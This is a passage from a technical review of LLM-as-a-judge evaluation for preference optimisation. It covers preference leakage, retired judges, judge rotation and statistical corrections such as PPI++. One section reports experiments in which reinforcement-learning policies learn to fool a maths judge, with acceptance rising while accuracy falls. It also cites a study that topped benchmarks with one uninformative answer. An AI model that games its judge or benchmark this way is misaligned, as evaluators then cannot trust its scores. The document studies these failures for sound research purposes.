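A judge can also be related to the model it evaluates by having supplied that model's training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025; not the Arena-Hard group) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge the copies against each other.

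On AlpacaEval 2, the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers beat the copy trained on Gemini's 55.1% of the time with GPT-4o as judge, but only 36.8% of the time with Gemini as judge. The preference leakage score measures the percentage by which each judge's win rate for the copy trained on its own answers exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that copy. The excess was 19.9% for GPT-4o and 16.9% for Gemini, which average to a score of 18.4%. When the two copies are about equally good, a score of 5% means that changing the judge moves the win rate by about 5 points.

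Li and colleagues repeated the Mistral experiment with weaker relations between judge and training data, and with DPO.

| Training method and relation | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the judge's own answers | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Fine-tuning on answers from the judge's student, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Fine-tuning on answers from the judge's student, new prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
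| Fine-tuning on answers from a close relative of the judge | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Fine-tuning on answers from a distant relative of the judge | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| DPO on the judge's preference labels | 7.7% | 2.7% | 5.2% |

Closely related pairs included GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, while distantly related pairs included GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Leakage was almost as strong when it passed through an intermediate student model, so a developer's model can inherit a judge's preferences even if the developer never used that judge.

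The most relevant result here is from the DPO experiment, in which an SFT model trained on human-written data produced two answers to each prompt and GPT-4o or Gemini only chose between them. The labeller's wording never entered the training data, which probably explains why leakage was much lower than with fine-tuning. Leakage could be higher in datasets where a model related to the judge also wrote the preferred answers.

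Li and colleagues published significance tests for the fine-tuned models but not for the DPO ones. If the two judges disagreed on 30% of AlpacaEval 2's prompts, the standard error would be about 1.9 points, so the 2.7% could easily be noise, though the 7.7% on Arena-Hard probably is not. Even a few points of leakage would be comparable to many published gains. But the experiment compares models trained on different labellers' preferences, so it does not show whether leakage favours SimPO over DPO when both use the same labels.

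A leakage score near zero does not prove that a judge is fair either. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 had an average score of −0.1% with the Mistral models, which could mean that neither judge favours its own student, or that the two have similar preferences and overrate both students.

Leakage does not seem to depend on judges recognising their students' answers. None of the three judges did much better than guessing when asked whether an answer came from a model trained on its own data. The answers did carry traces of their source, since a small text classifier could tell which of the three students wrote an answer 82.4% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic cues, the leakage score for GPT-4o and a newer Gemini judge fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting cues instead lowered it to 9.8%. Leakage was weakest on questions with definite answers, such as maths.

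### When the judge's score rises and quality does not

Training a model hard towards a flawed score will eventually exploit the flaws, a problem called over-optimisation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the usual way to plot it, with scores from the training reward model and a held-out reward model shown against KL divergence. KL divergence measures how far the trained model's answer probabilities have moved from the starting checkpoint. A widening gap between the two scores indicates over-optimisation.

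*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026, not the Wang who wrote the noise study) reports experiments in which small Qwen2.5 models were trained by reinforcement learning to solve GSM8K maths problems. The only reward was the opinion of a judge that did not see the correct solution, and there was no penalty for drifting from the starting model. The table shows how the 1.5-billion-parameter model's results on 200 held-out problems changed over 150 training steps.

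| Source of the reward | Answers the judge accepted (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B judge | 78 → 99 | 61 → 43 |
| Qwen2.5-3B judge | 69 → 90 | 61 → 59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B judge | 66 → 78 | 61 → 61 |
| Llama-3.2-3B judge | 65 → 93 | 61 → 44 |
| Known correct answers | – | 61 → 65 |

The last row is a control, in which the models were trained with the correct reward. On a larger set of 500 problems, these models improved by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the training procedure could raise accuracy when the reward was right. A smaller model, with 0.5 billion parameters, showed no clear gain even with the correct reward, so its failure to improve with the judges is not evidence against them. However, its fall from 33% to 9% with the weakest Qwen judge is evidence against them.

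A better judge delayed the problem. With the 1.5B judge, the acceptance rate for the smaller model's wrong answers rose halfway from its initial value to 100% in about 19 steps. With the 3B judge, this took about 26 steps, and three of the four runs with the 7B judge ended before reaching that point. The wrong answers that judges accepted were often fluent. In one that the 7B judge accepted, every step was correct until the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

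Wang used reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps producing new answers and can discover which errors the judge misses. Ordinary DPO has less opportunity to do this because it learns from a fixed set of pairs. But the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that DPO and related methods also get worse at high KL divergences.

Najafi and Fyshe's results show a related trade-off. They tested their models on ten sets of multiple-choice questions as well as on AlpacaEval 2. For DPO on the 360-million-parameter model, the most accurate checkpoint had an accuracy of 36.6% and a win rate of 57.1%. The checkpoint with the highest win rate reached 71.8%, but its accuracy was 35.0%. On the 8-billion-parameter model, choosing by win rate instead of accuracy raised the win rate by half a point and lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. Multiple-choice tests do not measure how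 helpful an answer is, so the higher win rate may still reflect a real improvement.

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) achieved top scores on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench by giving the same uninformative answer to every prompt.

### Unrelated judges, people and checkable answers

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends reserving one model family for judging and keeping it out of the systems under test. For preference optimisation, that family should also have no part in writing or labelling the training data. Leakage is low between distantly related models, which suggests that this would help. However, developers often don't disclose their training data, and models from different families learn from much of the same text.

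An unrelated judge also doesn't prevent over-optimisation. In Wang's experiment, the Llama judge was from a different family than the model in training, yet accuracy fell by 17 points. Agreement between unrelated judges doesn't prove that they are right, because they may all share a bias, which adding more judges would not remove. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that language-model judges' ratings of models' behaviour tended to match how the models described themselves, while human ratings of the same answers did not.

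Telling the judge to be impartial does not seem to reduce its bias towards related models. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4 on human-labelled pairs of answers in which one answer came from a model related to GPT-4. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly chose the related model's answer than wrongly rejected it. The difference was 17.8 points with ordinary instructions, 18.3 with a warning against bias and 15.6 with step-by-step reasoning.

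Human raters are the most direct check on whether a gain is real, but they have to compare answers from the competing methods. A study with 100 prompts can reveal a badly inflated score but is too small to confirm a 3-point lead.

Tasks with verifiable answers are cheaper, and they can reveal a loss of accuracy that the judge misses. They are less useful for detecting leakage, because leakage is weakest on these tasks. A model that keeps its maths score may still win on writing tasks because it learned the labeller's preferences, which a related judge shares.

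Researchers could test for this taste by having two unrelated models label the same pairs of answers, training every method on each set of labels, and using both models as judges. If SimPO led DPO by 5 points when the labeller and judge were the same and by 1 point when they differed, most of its lead would depend on the match. The test would double the number of training runs and would miss any tastes that the two models share.

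## What happens when the judge is changed or withdrawn

On 26 March 2026 OpenAI shut down gpt-4-1106-preview, the version of GPT-4 Turbo that was the standard judge for AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v0.1. Users had six months' notice, according to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retired models. A later entry in the list gives a second shutdown date for the same model, 23 October 2026, which has also passed. OpenAI shut down GPT-4-0314, which generated Arena-Hard's baseline answers, on the same day in March, but this does less harm because the answers survive as text.

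Anyone who kept a model's answers and the judge's verdicts can still recalculate the model's score, run a paired test or refit the length control. But unless OpenAI grants dedicated access, which it sometimes does, nobody can score a new model on the old scale or rerun the old judge to check a verdict. A new judge can score old and new answers together, which gives a fair comparison on a new scale. The length-controlled win rate would then need new estimates of prompt difficulty, because Dubois and colleagues derived theirs from the old judge's verdicts.

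OpenAI suggested GPT-5 or GPT-4.1 as replacements. AlpacaEval 2 uses the probabilities behind the judge's verdict, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the original GPT-5 models do not return them and that GPT-6 Astra rejects requests for them. With any of these models as the judge, AlpacaEval 2 would have to record plain wins and losses, which are noisier. GPT-4.1 does return probabilities and has no shutdown date on OpenAI's list, while the August 2025 version of GPT-5 shuts down on 11 December 2026.

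### Substitute judges

*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) keeps the 805 AlpacaEval prompts but uses GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, and compares each trained model with the same model before preference optimisation. This comparison suits small models, which would seldom beat GPT-4 Turbo, the AlpacaEval 2 baseline. However, a score of 50% means that preference optimisation made the model no better, so the results share little with AlpacaEval 2 except the prompts. Models with different starting points also have different baselines.

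*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) used GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini to score the same methods on AlpacaEval 2 and reports consistent conclusions. This helps check that a result doesn't depend on one model, but all three judges come from OpenAI, so they may share preferences that people don't have.

### Preference-optimised models below their starting point

In *LSC-DPO*, Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) propose a DPO variant that adjusts β during training to stop the loss from flattening out too early. They left Arena-Hard out of their main results because its judge had been shut down. To see what a new judge would do, they had GPT-4.1 score nine checkpoints released by Meng and colleagues, and they report the results in an appendix. The checkpoints come from the SimPO paper's Llama-3 base setting, in which the SFT model is a pretrained Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on UltraChat.

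The table shows Arena-Hard scores in per cent, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | v0.1, original judge | v0.1, GPT-4.1 | v2.0 hard prompts, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 3.3 (2.6–4.0) | 26.4 (24.5–28.1) | 9.2 (8.4–10.0) |
| CPO | 11.6 (10.4–13.2) | 22.4 (21.1–24.0) | 7.4 (6.7–8.3) |
| SimPO | 23.4 (21.6–25.4) | 20.1 (18.4–22.2) | 1.8 (1.4–2.2) |
| DPO | 15.9 (14.1–18.1) | 16.3 (14.9–17.9) | 2.3 (1.9–2.7) |
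| R-DPO | 17.2 (15.7–18.5) | 14.5 (13.2–15.8) | 1.4 (1.1–1.7) |
| IPO | 17.8 (16.0–19.5) | 13.4 (12.1–14.9) | 1.4 (1.1–1.8) |
| ORPO | 10.8 (9.6–12.3) | 12.4 (11.2–13.6) | 1.1 (0.7–1.5) |
| KTO | 12.5 (10.9–14.2) | 10.3 (9.2–11.4) | 0.7 (0.5–1.0) |
| SLiC-HF | 10.3 (8.9–11.5) | 7.7 (6.8–8.5) | 0.5 (0.3–0.7) |

The original scores come from the SimPO paper's appendix, which includes intervals. The paper's main table has lower values for CPO (5.8) and SLiC-HF (6.0).

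Every method improved on the SFT model under the original judge, but when GPT-4.1 is the judge, all eight preference-optimised models score below the SFT model on both versions of the benchmark. SimPO still beats DPO on v0.1, but its lead falls from 7.5 points to 3.8. On v2.0, where the baseline answers come from OpenAI's o3-mini, both methods win so rarely that DPO's lead of 0.5 points means little.

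The intervals are far too narrow for sampling noise to explain the SFT model's rise. A more lenient judge doesn't explain it either, because leniency would have raised the other scores too. The SFT model gained 23 points and CPO 11, while none of the other seven moved by more than 4.4. The Spearman correlation between the old and new rankings is 0.82 among those seven and 0.05 across all nine models.

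GPT-4.1 could be biased towards answers from the SFT model and CPO, but length would not explain why. In the original evaluation, the SFT model's answers were the shortest of the nine, at 437 tokens on average, and CPO's were the longest, at 800. A newer judge might also detect errors in polished answers that the old one missed. That should have lowered the scores of SimPO and DPO, but it would hardly have multiplied the SFT model's odds of winning by ten.

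The generation settings may also have differed. Meng and colleagues always took the most probable next token on Arena-Hard, while Qu and colleagues don't state the settings for their re-evaluation. A different temperature or length limit could change the answers, but it would normally apply to all nine models.

That leaves a fault in the SFT run, such as loading the wrong checkpoint or using the wrong prompt format. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much stronger starting model, scored 22.3% with the original judge, so confusing the two models could produce a score like 26.4%. Nothing in the paper indicates that this happened, and a fault in one run would not explain CPO's gain. A fault is still the simplest explanation for a single score that is such an extreme outlier, and the same fault would have carried over to v2.0. The smaller shifts probably come from the change of judge.

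If Meng and colleagues still have the SFT model's original answers, someone could use GPT-4.1 to judge them and find out why the scores differ. A score near 26% would suggest that the change of judge caused the difference, while a score near 3% would suggest the checkpoint or the generation settings did. Until somebody runs this test, the result is weak evidence that preference optimisation made these models worse.

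Qu and colleagues don't name the judge they used for their main results, on AlpacaEval 2. They report a length-controlled win rate of 22.7% for their Llama model, compared with 19.2% for DPO, and say that they followed the benchmark's official settings. But the official judge is the same retired model whose absence made them drop Arena-Hard. They do name the judge, GPT-4-0613, for their test on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences.

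The AlpacaEval 2 results in the LSC-DPO paper may date from before the original judge was shut down. The paper's SFT and DPO models scored 6.8% and 19.2%, close to the 6.2% and 18.2% in the SimPO paper, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that they had the same judge. If the judge was a substitute, the LSC-DPO paper's objection to Arena-Hard applies to AlpacaEval 2 as well. The paper also gives no Arena-Hard score for LSC-DPO itself, so readers can't tell whether it would do as poorly as the other methods.

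### Total evaluation error

An ordinary error bar treats the judge and its instructions as fixed. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, adds the variation that comes from choosing them and calls the result total evaluation error. In simplified form, a score averaged over n prompts, M judges and V wordings of the instructions has the variance

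$$\text{Var}(\bar{s}) \approx \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}\times\text{judge}}}{nM}.$$

The last term covers disagreements between judges about particular answers, beyond differences in their overall strictness. Adding prompts reduces only the first and last terms, so a benchmark with one judge and one wording keeps the second and third at full size, however many prompts it uses.

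In Messing's applications to safety ratings and political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

Messing also used 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, which three judges had each scored with five wordings. The aim was to estimate the average over all 15 combinations. Ordinary 95% intervals from one judge and one wording contained this average about 95% of the time with 100 comparisons, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. The extra data narrowed each interval around the average for its own judge and wording, which differed from the overall average.

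The choice of judge usually mattered more than the choice of wording. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark, the terms involving the judge accounted for 73% of the variance of the average score, while wording alone accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost.

Averaging over judges and wordings also brought verdicts closer to those of human voters on Chatbot Arena. Agreement rose from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges graded answers from 1 to 5, but only from 68.3% to 69.6% when they compared two answers directly, as they do on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

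These corrected errors apply to one model's score and do not transfer directly to the gap between two models. Messing acknowledges that the framework leaves out interactions between the judge and the evaluated model.

### Offsets cancel, particular likings do not

Suppose judge j scores models A and B. Each score has three parts, apart from random noise:

$$S_{A,j} = q_A + o_j + t_{A,j}, \qquad S_{B,j} = q_B + o_j + t_{B,j}$$

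Here q is the model's average score over all judges. The offset o_j is judge j's general leniency, which is the same for both models. The interaction t is the judge's particular liking for one model, over and above that leniency. Subtracting one score from the other gives

$$S_{B,j} - S_{A,j} = (q_B - q_A) + (t_{B,j} - t_{A,j}).$$

Subtracting one method's score from the other's cancels the judge's general leniency, so even a very lenient judge can measure the gap correctly. Any difference in the judge's bias towards each method remains, and using more prompts does not reduce it.

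*Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* reports length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 under two judges for SimPO and UIDPO, both trained from Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Model | GPT-4 Turbo as judge (%) | Llama-3.3-70B as judge (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 51.9 | 60.8 | +8.9 |
| UIDPO | 49.0 | 63.2 | +14.2 |
| SimPO's lead | +2.9 | −2.4 | −5.3 |

SimPO led by 2.9 points under the other judge, but Llama raised UIDPO's score by 5.3 points more than SimPO's, which put UIDPO ahead by 2.4. Some of this may be noise, since the paper puts the error in these scores at about 2.5 points. The raw win rate changed less, with SimPO going from 2.6 points ahead to 0.1 behind. Even so, a paper that used only one of these judges could have reported either method as the winner, depending on which judge it used.

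*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger set of scores. Five models answered each of the 80 MT-Bench questions ten times, and the same five models graded all the answers. The next table shows two of the models.

| Judge | Grade for GPT-5.2 | Grade for Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.91 | 7.96 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.81 | 9.06 | −0.25 |
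| GPT-5.2 | 8.67 | 7.91 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.71 | 9.62 | +0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.49 | 8.52 | −0.03 |

Gemini grades both models more than a point higher than Claude does, but the two judges nearly agree on the gap between the models. GPT-5.2 is the exception, because it grades its own answers well above Claude's. On average, it leads Claude by 0.10 across the five judges, but trails by 0.06 when its own grades are excluded.

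Zhu and colleagues attribute more than 94% of the variance in a model's score to the choice of judge when one judge grades one answer per question. Most of this variance does not affect a comparison of similar models, because it comes from some judges being harsher than others towards all the models, which cancels when the same judge grades them all. For the three strongest models (GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini), the published grades imply that only about 6% of the judge variance comes from judges favouring particular models. That share rises to 39% when the two weaker models are included, mainly because some judges mark weak answers down much more than others.

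DPO variants trained from the same SFT model resemble each other, so they are probably closer to the 6% case. If so, Messing's corrected errors would be too wide for the gap between two variants, and an ordinary paired error would be too narrow. Even 6% can decide a close ranking, as GPT-5.2's lead over Claude shows.

A judge's preference is a bias only if people don't share it. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), which studies when AI agents should interrupt their users, tested whether an OpenAI judge favoured requests written by OpenAI models. On a scale from −1 to +1, the judge's preference for the readability of the OpenAI requests was 0.50 and human annotators' was 0.38, so the judge exceeded them by only 0.12 (interval 0.03 to 0.23). The paper recommends checking any substitute judge against human-labelled pairs before using it.

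### Rotating the judges

If five judges are priced the same, having all of them score every answer costs five times as much as using one. Zhu and colleagues propose a rotation that costs no more than a single judge. The experimenter shuffles the prompts and assigns the first to judge 1, the second to judge 2 and so on, returning to judge 1 after judge 5. On AlpacaEval 2, each judge would score the answers to 161 of the 805 prompts. Because every judge has an equal share, the average score estimates what the whole panel would have given.

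With a larger budget, the rotation continues over several answers to each prompt. If B is the number of verdicts per prompt and K is the number of judges, the variance from everything except the choice of prompts is as follows.

| Allocation | Variance | Top model differs from the panel's (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Every judge scores each answer | (Kσ²_answer + σ²_residual)/(nB) | 27 |
| A random judge scores each answer | (σ²_answer + σ²_judge + σ²_residual)/(nB) | 33 |
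| Rotation | (σ²_answer + σ²_residual)/(nB) | 20 |

The residual includes disagreements about particular answers. The last column comes from repeatedly sampling the MT-Bench data, with five verdicts per question. Using a single judge for the whole benchmark did worst, giving a different top model from the panel's 51% of the time. Rotating judges works better than having every judge score the same answer because the five verdicts cover five answers instead of one, which reduces answer noise.

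When comparing two models, the same judge should assess both on each prompt, so that the judge's offset cancels within each pair. Rotating the judges also averages their individual preferences, but it cannot remove a preference that most of the panel shares. The panel should also exclude the models under test, because GPT-5.2 led Claude on average only when its own vote was counted.

Rotating judges across prompts gives little information about whether the judges disagree, because each one scores only some of the prompts. If the lead of one DPO variant over another has a standard error of 1.3 points on all 805 prompts, the standard error is 2.9 points on the 161 prompts scored by a single judge. A group that wants to know whether a lead depends on the judge should have every judge score all the stored answers and report the lead separately for each judge.

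### Open-weight judges

A group that saves the weights of an open model can run it as a judge for as long as suitable hardware and software exist. OpenAI, by contrast, promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but may give as little as two weeks for a preview model. Even with saved weights, scores can depend on the exact version, the numerical precision, the instructions and the decoding settings, so a paper should record these too. UIDPO's judge, for example, was a variant of Llama-3.3-70B labelled "Turbo", and another release of that model might give slightly different scores.

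Open-weight judges can be less accurate. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the average grades that GPT-5.2, Gemini and Claude each gave the five models spanned 2.6 to 2.7 points. Llama-3.3-70B's spanned only 0.7 points, but still placed the three strongest models above the other two. Qwen 2.5 7B gave all five between 7.87 and 8.02 and tied itself for first, although the panel ranked it last. A small judge like this would be cheap and permanently available, but of little use for telling DPO variants apart.

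Both open judges date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Llama-3.3-70B also clearly preferred padded answers in the tests described earlier. A judge that never changes keeps such faults, and developers who have its weights can train models directly to exploit them. Before adopting an open judge, a group could use it to score answers for which the group already has GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts. This would show how closely the two judges agree on the gaps between methods, though not which is closer to human judgements.

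## Correcting judge scores with human labels

Researchers can estimate how often a judge is wrong, and in which direction, by comparing its scores with human labels on a sample of the same answers. They can then use this estimate to correct the judge's score on the whole benchmark. If they replace the judge, they can reuse the labels by having the new judge score the same answers.

### From the true win rate to the observed one

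Suppose a judge decides whether each evaluated answer beats the baseline answer, and treat people's verdicts as the truth for now. The judge's sensitivity q₁ is the share of true wins that it calls wins, and its specificity q₀ is the share of true losses that it calls losses. If the true win rate is θ, the judge's wins consist of correctly recognised wins, θq₁, and losses mistaken for wins, (1 − θ)(1 − q₀). The observed win rate is therefore

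$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0) = (1-q_0) + \theta J, \qquad J = q_0 + q_1 - 1.$$

J, known as Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 gives a score of 30% to a model that never wins and 90% to one that always wins. It overrates models with a true win rate below 75% and underrates those above it.

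Solving the equation for θ gives an estimator that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p - (1-\hat q_0)}{\hat J}.$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply it to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set of answers that both people and the judge have labelled.

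### The error bar on a corrected score

The corrected score inherits errors from the calibration set as well as from the benchmark. With n prompts that only the judge has scored, m₁ human-labelled wins and m₀ human-labelled losses, its variance is approximately

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right].$$

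Lee and colleagues build a 95% interval from this formula. They first add a few artificial successes and failures to each count and shift the centre slightly, which makes the interval more reliable in small samples.

Suppose people label 200 of the 805 AlpacaEval 2 prompts for a model with a true win rate of 50%, and find 100 wins and 100 losses. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.7, so J is 0.5. The terms in brackets give a standard error of 3.7 points, and dividing by J doubles it to 7.3. The 200 human labels alone would give a standard error of 3.5 points.

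Dividing the labels unevenly between wins and losses can help. For a fairly accurate judge, Lee and colleagues derive the rule

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} \approx \Big(\frac{1}{\hat p} - 1\Big)\sqrt{\frac{1-q_0}{1-q_1}}.$$

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.9 gives a win rate of 31%, the best split of 200 human labels is about 49 true wins and 151 true losses. A pilot sample with ten of each provides the first estimates of the judge's error rates. The split is hard to achieve because nobody knows whether an answer is a true win until a person has labelled it.

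Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena votes for six models, using 10% of each model's comparisons for calibration. Over 100 random splits, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, far too wide to tell DPO variants apart.

The correction also had mixed effects on the ranking of the six models, even though neighbouring models were at least 5.8 points apart.

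| Judge | Share used for calibration | Correct ranking, raw scores | Correct ranking, corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1 already ranked the models well, and correcting its scores with a small calibration set did more harm by adding noise than good by removing bias. With a larger calibration set, the correction did more good than harm, but the corrected scores still did worse than the raw scores had when 90% of the data was available for testing.

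### A false gap between two equal methods

The correction can make a comparison worse if two methods share one calibration set. Suppose models A and B both have a true win rate of 50%, but B writes longer answers and the judge is biased towards length. The judge then labels more of B's wins correctly than of A's, but it also mislabels more of B's losses as wins.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
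| True win rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Judge's score | 55% | 65% |
| Corrected with pooled values (0.85 and 0.65) | 40% | 60% |
| Corrected with each model's own values | 50% | 50% |

The pooled correction doubles a false gap of 10 points to 20. Because it uses the same q₀ and J for both models, 1 − q₀ cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, and the corrected gap is the observed gap divided by J. The correction therefore enlarges every gap, real or false, and never changes which model scores higher. It doesn't make the gap more significant, because the standard error grows by at least the same factor.

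Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows the same failure on real data. Two judges read the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro questions, without the final answers, and decided whether it led to the right answer. On biology questions, one of the judges, Mistral Large, accepted 99% of Qwen's correct solutions but only 75% of Gemma's. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in points, with 95% intervals in brackets. The shared correction applies the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers to both models.

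| | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Mistral Large, uncorrected | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Shared correction | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Separate corrections | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |

The shared correction turned Gemma's true lead in biology into a 33-point deficit. Separate corrections avoided this false certainty, but the biology interval is so wide that it is almost uninformative.

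Fiedler recommends comparing J between the models before sharing a calibration set, but warns that a small difference doesn't prove that sharing is safe. In the example, J is 0.5 for both A and B, yet sharing would not be safe. A judge that favours one model tends to have higher sensitivity and lower specificity on that model's outputs. These changes almost cancel out in J, but both raise the model's score. Researchers should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

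Lee and colleagues argue that calibration data can be reused because sensitivity and specificity do not depend on the share of correct answers. In their simulation, the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased when the calibration and test sets had different shares of correct answers, while three other estimators that used the calibration set did not. The correction still requires the judge to make errors at the same rates on both sets. They acknowledge that differences in length or style can break this assumption, and suggest estimating the rates separately for short and long answers. Preference optimisation changes more than length, so each method needs human labels on its own answers.

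### Prediction-powered inference

Once each method has its own labels, there is a more precise way to use them. Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, takes the judge's average score on the unlabelled prompts and adds the average gap between human and judge verdicts on the labelled ones:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{unlabelled}} z_i + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\text{labelled}} (h_j - z_j).$$

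Here h is the human verdict and z is the judge's. If the judge gives model B an average of 65% on both the labelled and unlabelled prompts, but people give it 50% on the labelled ones, the 15-point gap is subtracted and the estimate is 65 − 15 = 50%. The method does not need the judge's sensitivity or specificity, so the judge's verdicts can also be probabilities, as on AlpacaEval 2. The labelled prompts must be a random sample of the benchmark, since otherwise the average gap between judge and human verdicts may not apply to the rest.

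The variance of the estimate is Var(z)/n + Var(h − z)/m, compared with Var(h)/m for the human labels alone. PPI is therefore more precise only if the gap between human and judge varies less than the human verdicts. For model A, Var(h − z) is 0.2475 and Var(h) is 0.25, so the correction is about as noisy as the human labels, and the judge's verdicts on the other prompts add further noise.

A refinement called PPI++ avoids this loss by giving the judge less weight:

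$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar h_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,(\bar z_{\text{unlabelled}} - \bar z_{\text{labelled}}).$$

If the judge scores the unlabelled prompts higher than the labelled ones, the labelled sample probably understates the model's performance, so the correction raises the human average by a fraction λ of the difference. Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 leaves the human average unchanged. The best value depends on how strongly human and judge verdicts are correlated, and is 0.38 for model A.

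| Method, with 200 human labels on AlpacaEval 2 | Standard error for model A (points) |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 7.3 |
| PPI | 4.1 |
| Human labels alone | 3.5 |
| PPI++ | 3.2 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI always has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples. They also show that for yes/no verdicts, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any well-behaved estimator can be without further assumptions. In this example, though, 200 human labels with PPI++ give only about as much precision as 247 human labels alone.

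In Fiedler's experiment, PPI++ estimated Gemma's lead in maths at −0.9 points (−8.4 to 5.9), close to the truth. In biology it identified the right winner but overestimated the lead at 14.9 points (5.9 to 23.7). Fiedler links the overestimate to the judge's poor quality, but PPI++ is nearly unbiased even with a poor judge, so an unrepresentative calibration set may be a better explanation. The estimate with the other judge was almost as high, but both estimates used the same human labels.

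To compare two DPO variants, a researcher can apply PPI++ to the difference between their scores on each prompt. People would label both models' answers to the same prompts, which keeps the advantage of a paired comparison.

### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how many human labels a judge can save. If ρ is the correlation between human and judge verdicts, PPI++ makes each human label worth at most

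$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels, however many prompts the judge scores. They prove that no other unbiased estimator can do better with yes/no verdicts on randomly chosen prompts, unless it uses extra knowledge about the prompts or the judge.

Their main theorem concerns a judge that agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task. For such a judge, ρ² is at most 0.5, so it can at best halve the number of human labels needed. Measuring a strong model's score means measuring how often it fails, and such a judge errs at least as often as the model fails.

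In experiments, the best possible saving was usually smaller. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, the value of a human label stayed below two for all six models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, it exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes/no verdicts raised the value slightly above two for Llama-3-70B, which was about 5% less accurate than its judge.

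The theorem doesn't cover every comparison of DPO variants. Swapping wins and losses leaves ρ² unchanged, so with a judge that agrees with people 70% of the time, the theorem applies to win rates of at least 70% or at most 30%. The general formula also covers a model that wins half its comparisons. In that case, a judge that is equally accurate on wins and losses has to agree with people more than 85% of the time for adding its scores to help as much as doubling the number of human labels. With 70% agreement, roughly what Zheng and colleagues found for the most closely matched models on MT-Bench, adding the judge's scores only helps as much as having 1.19 times as many human labels.

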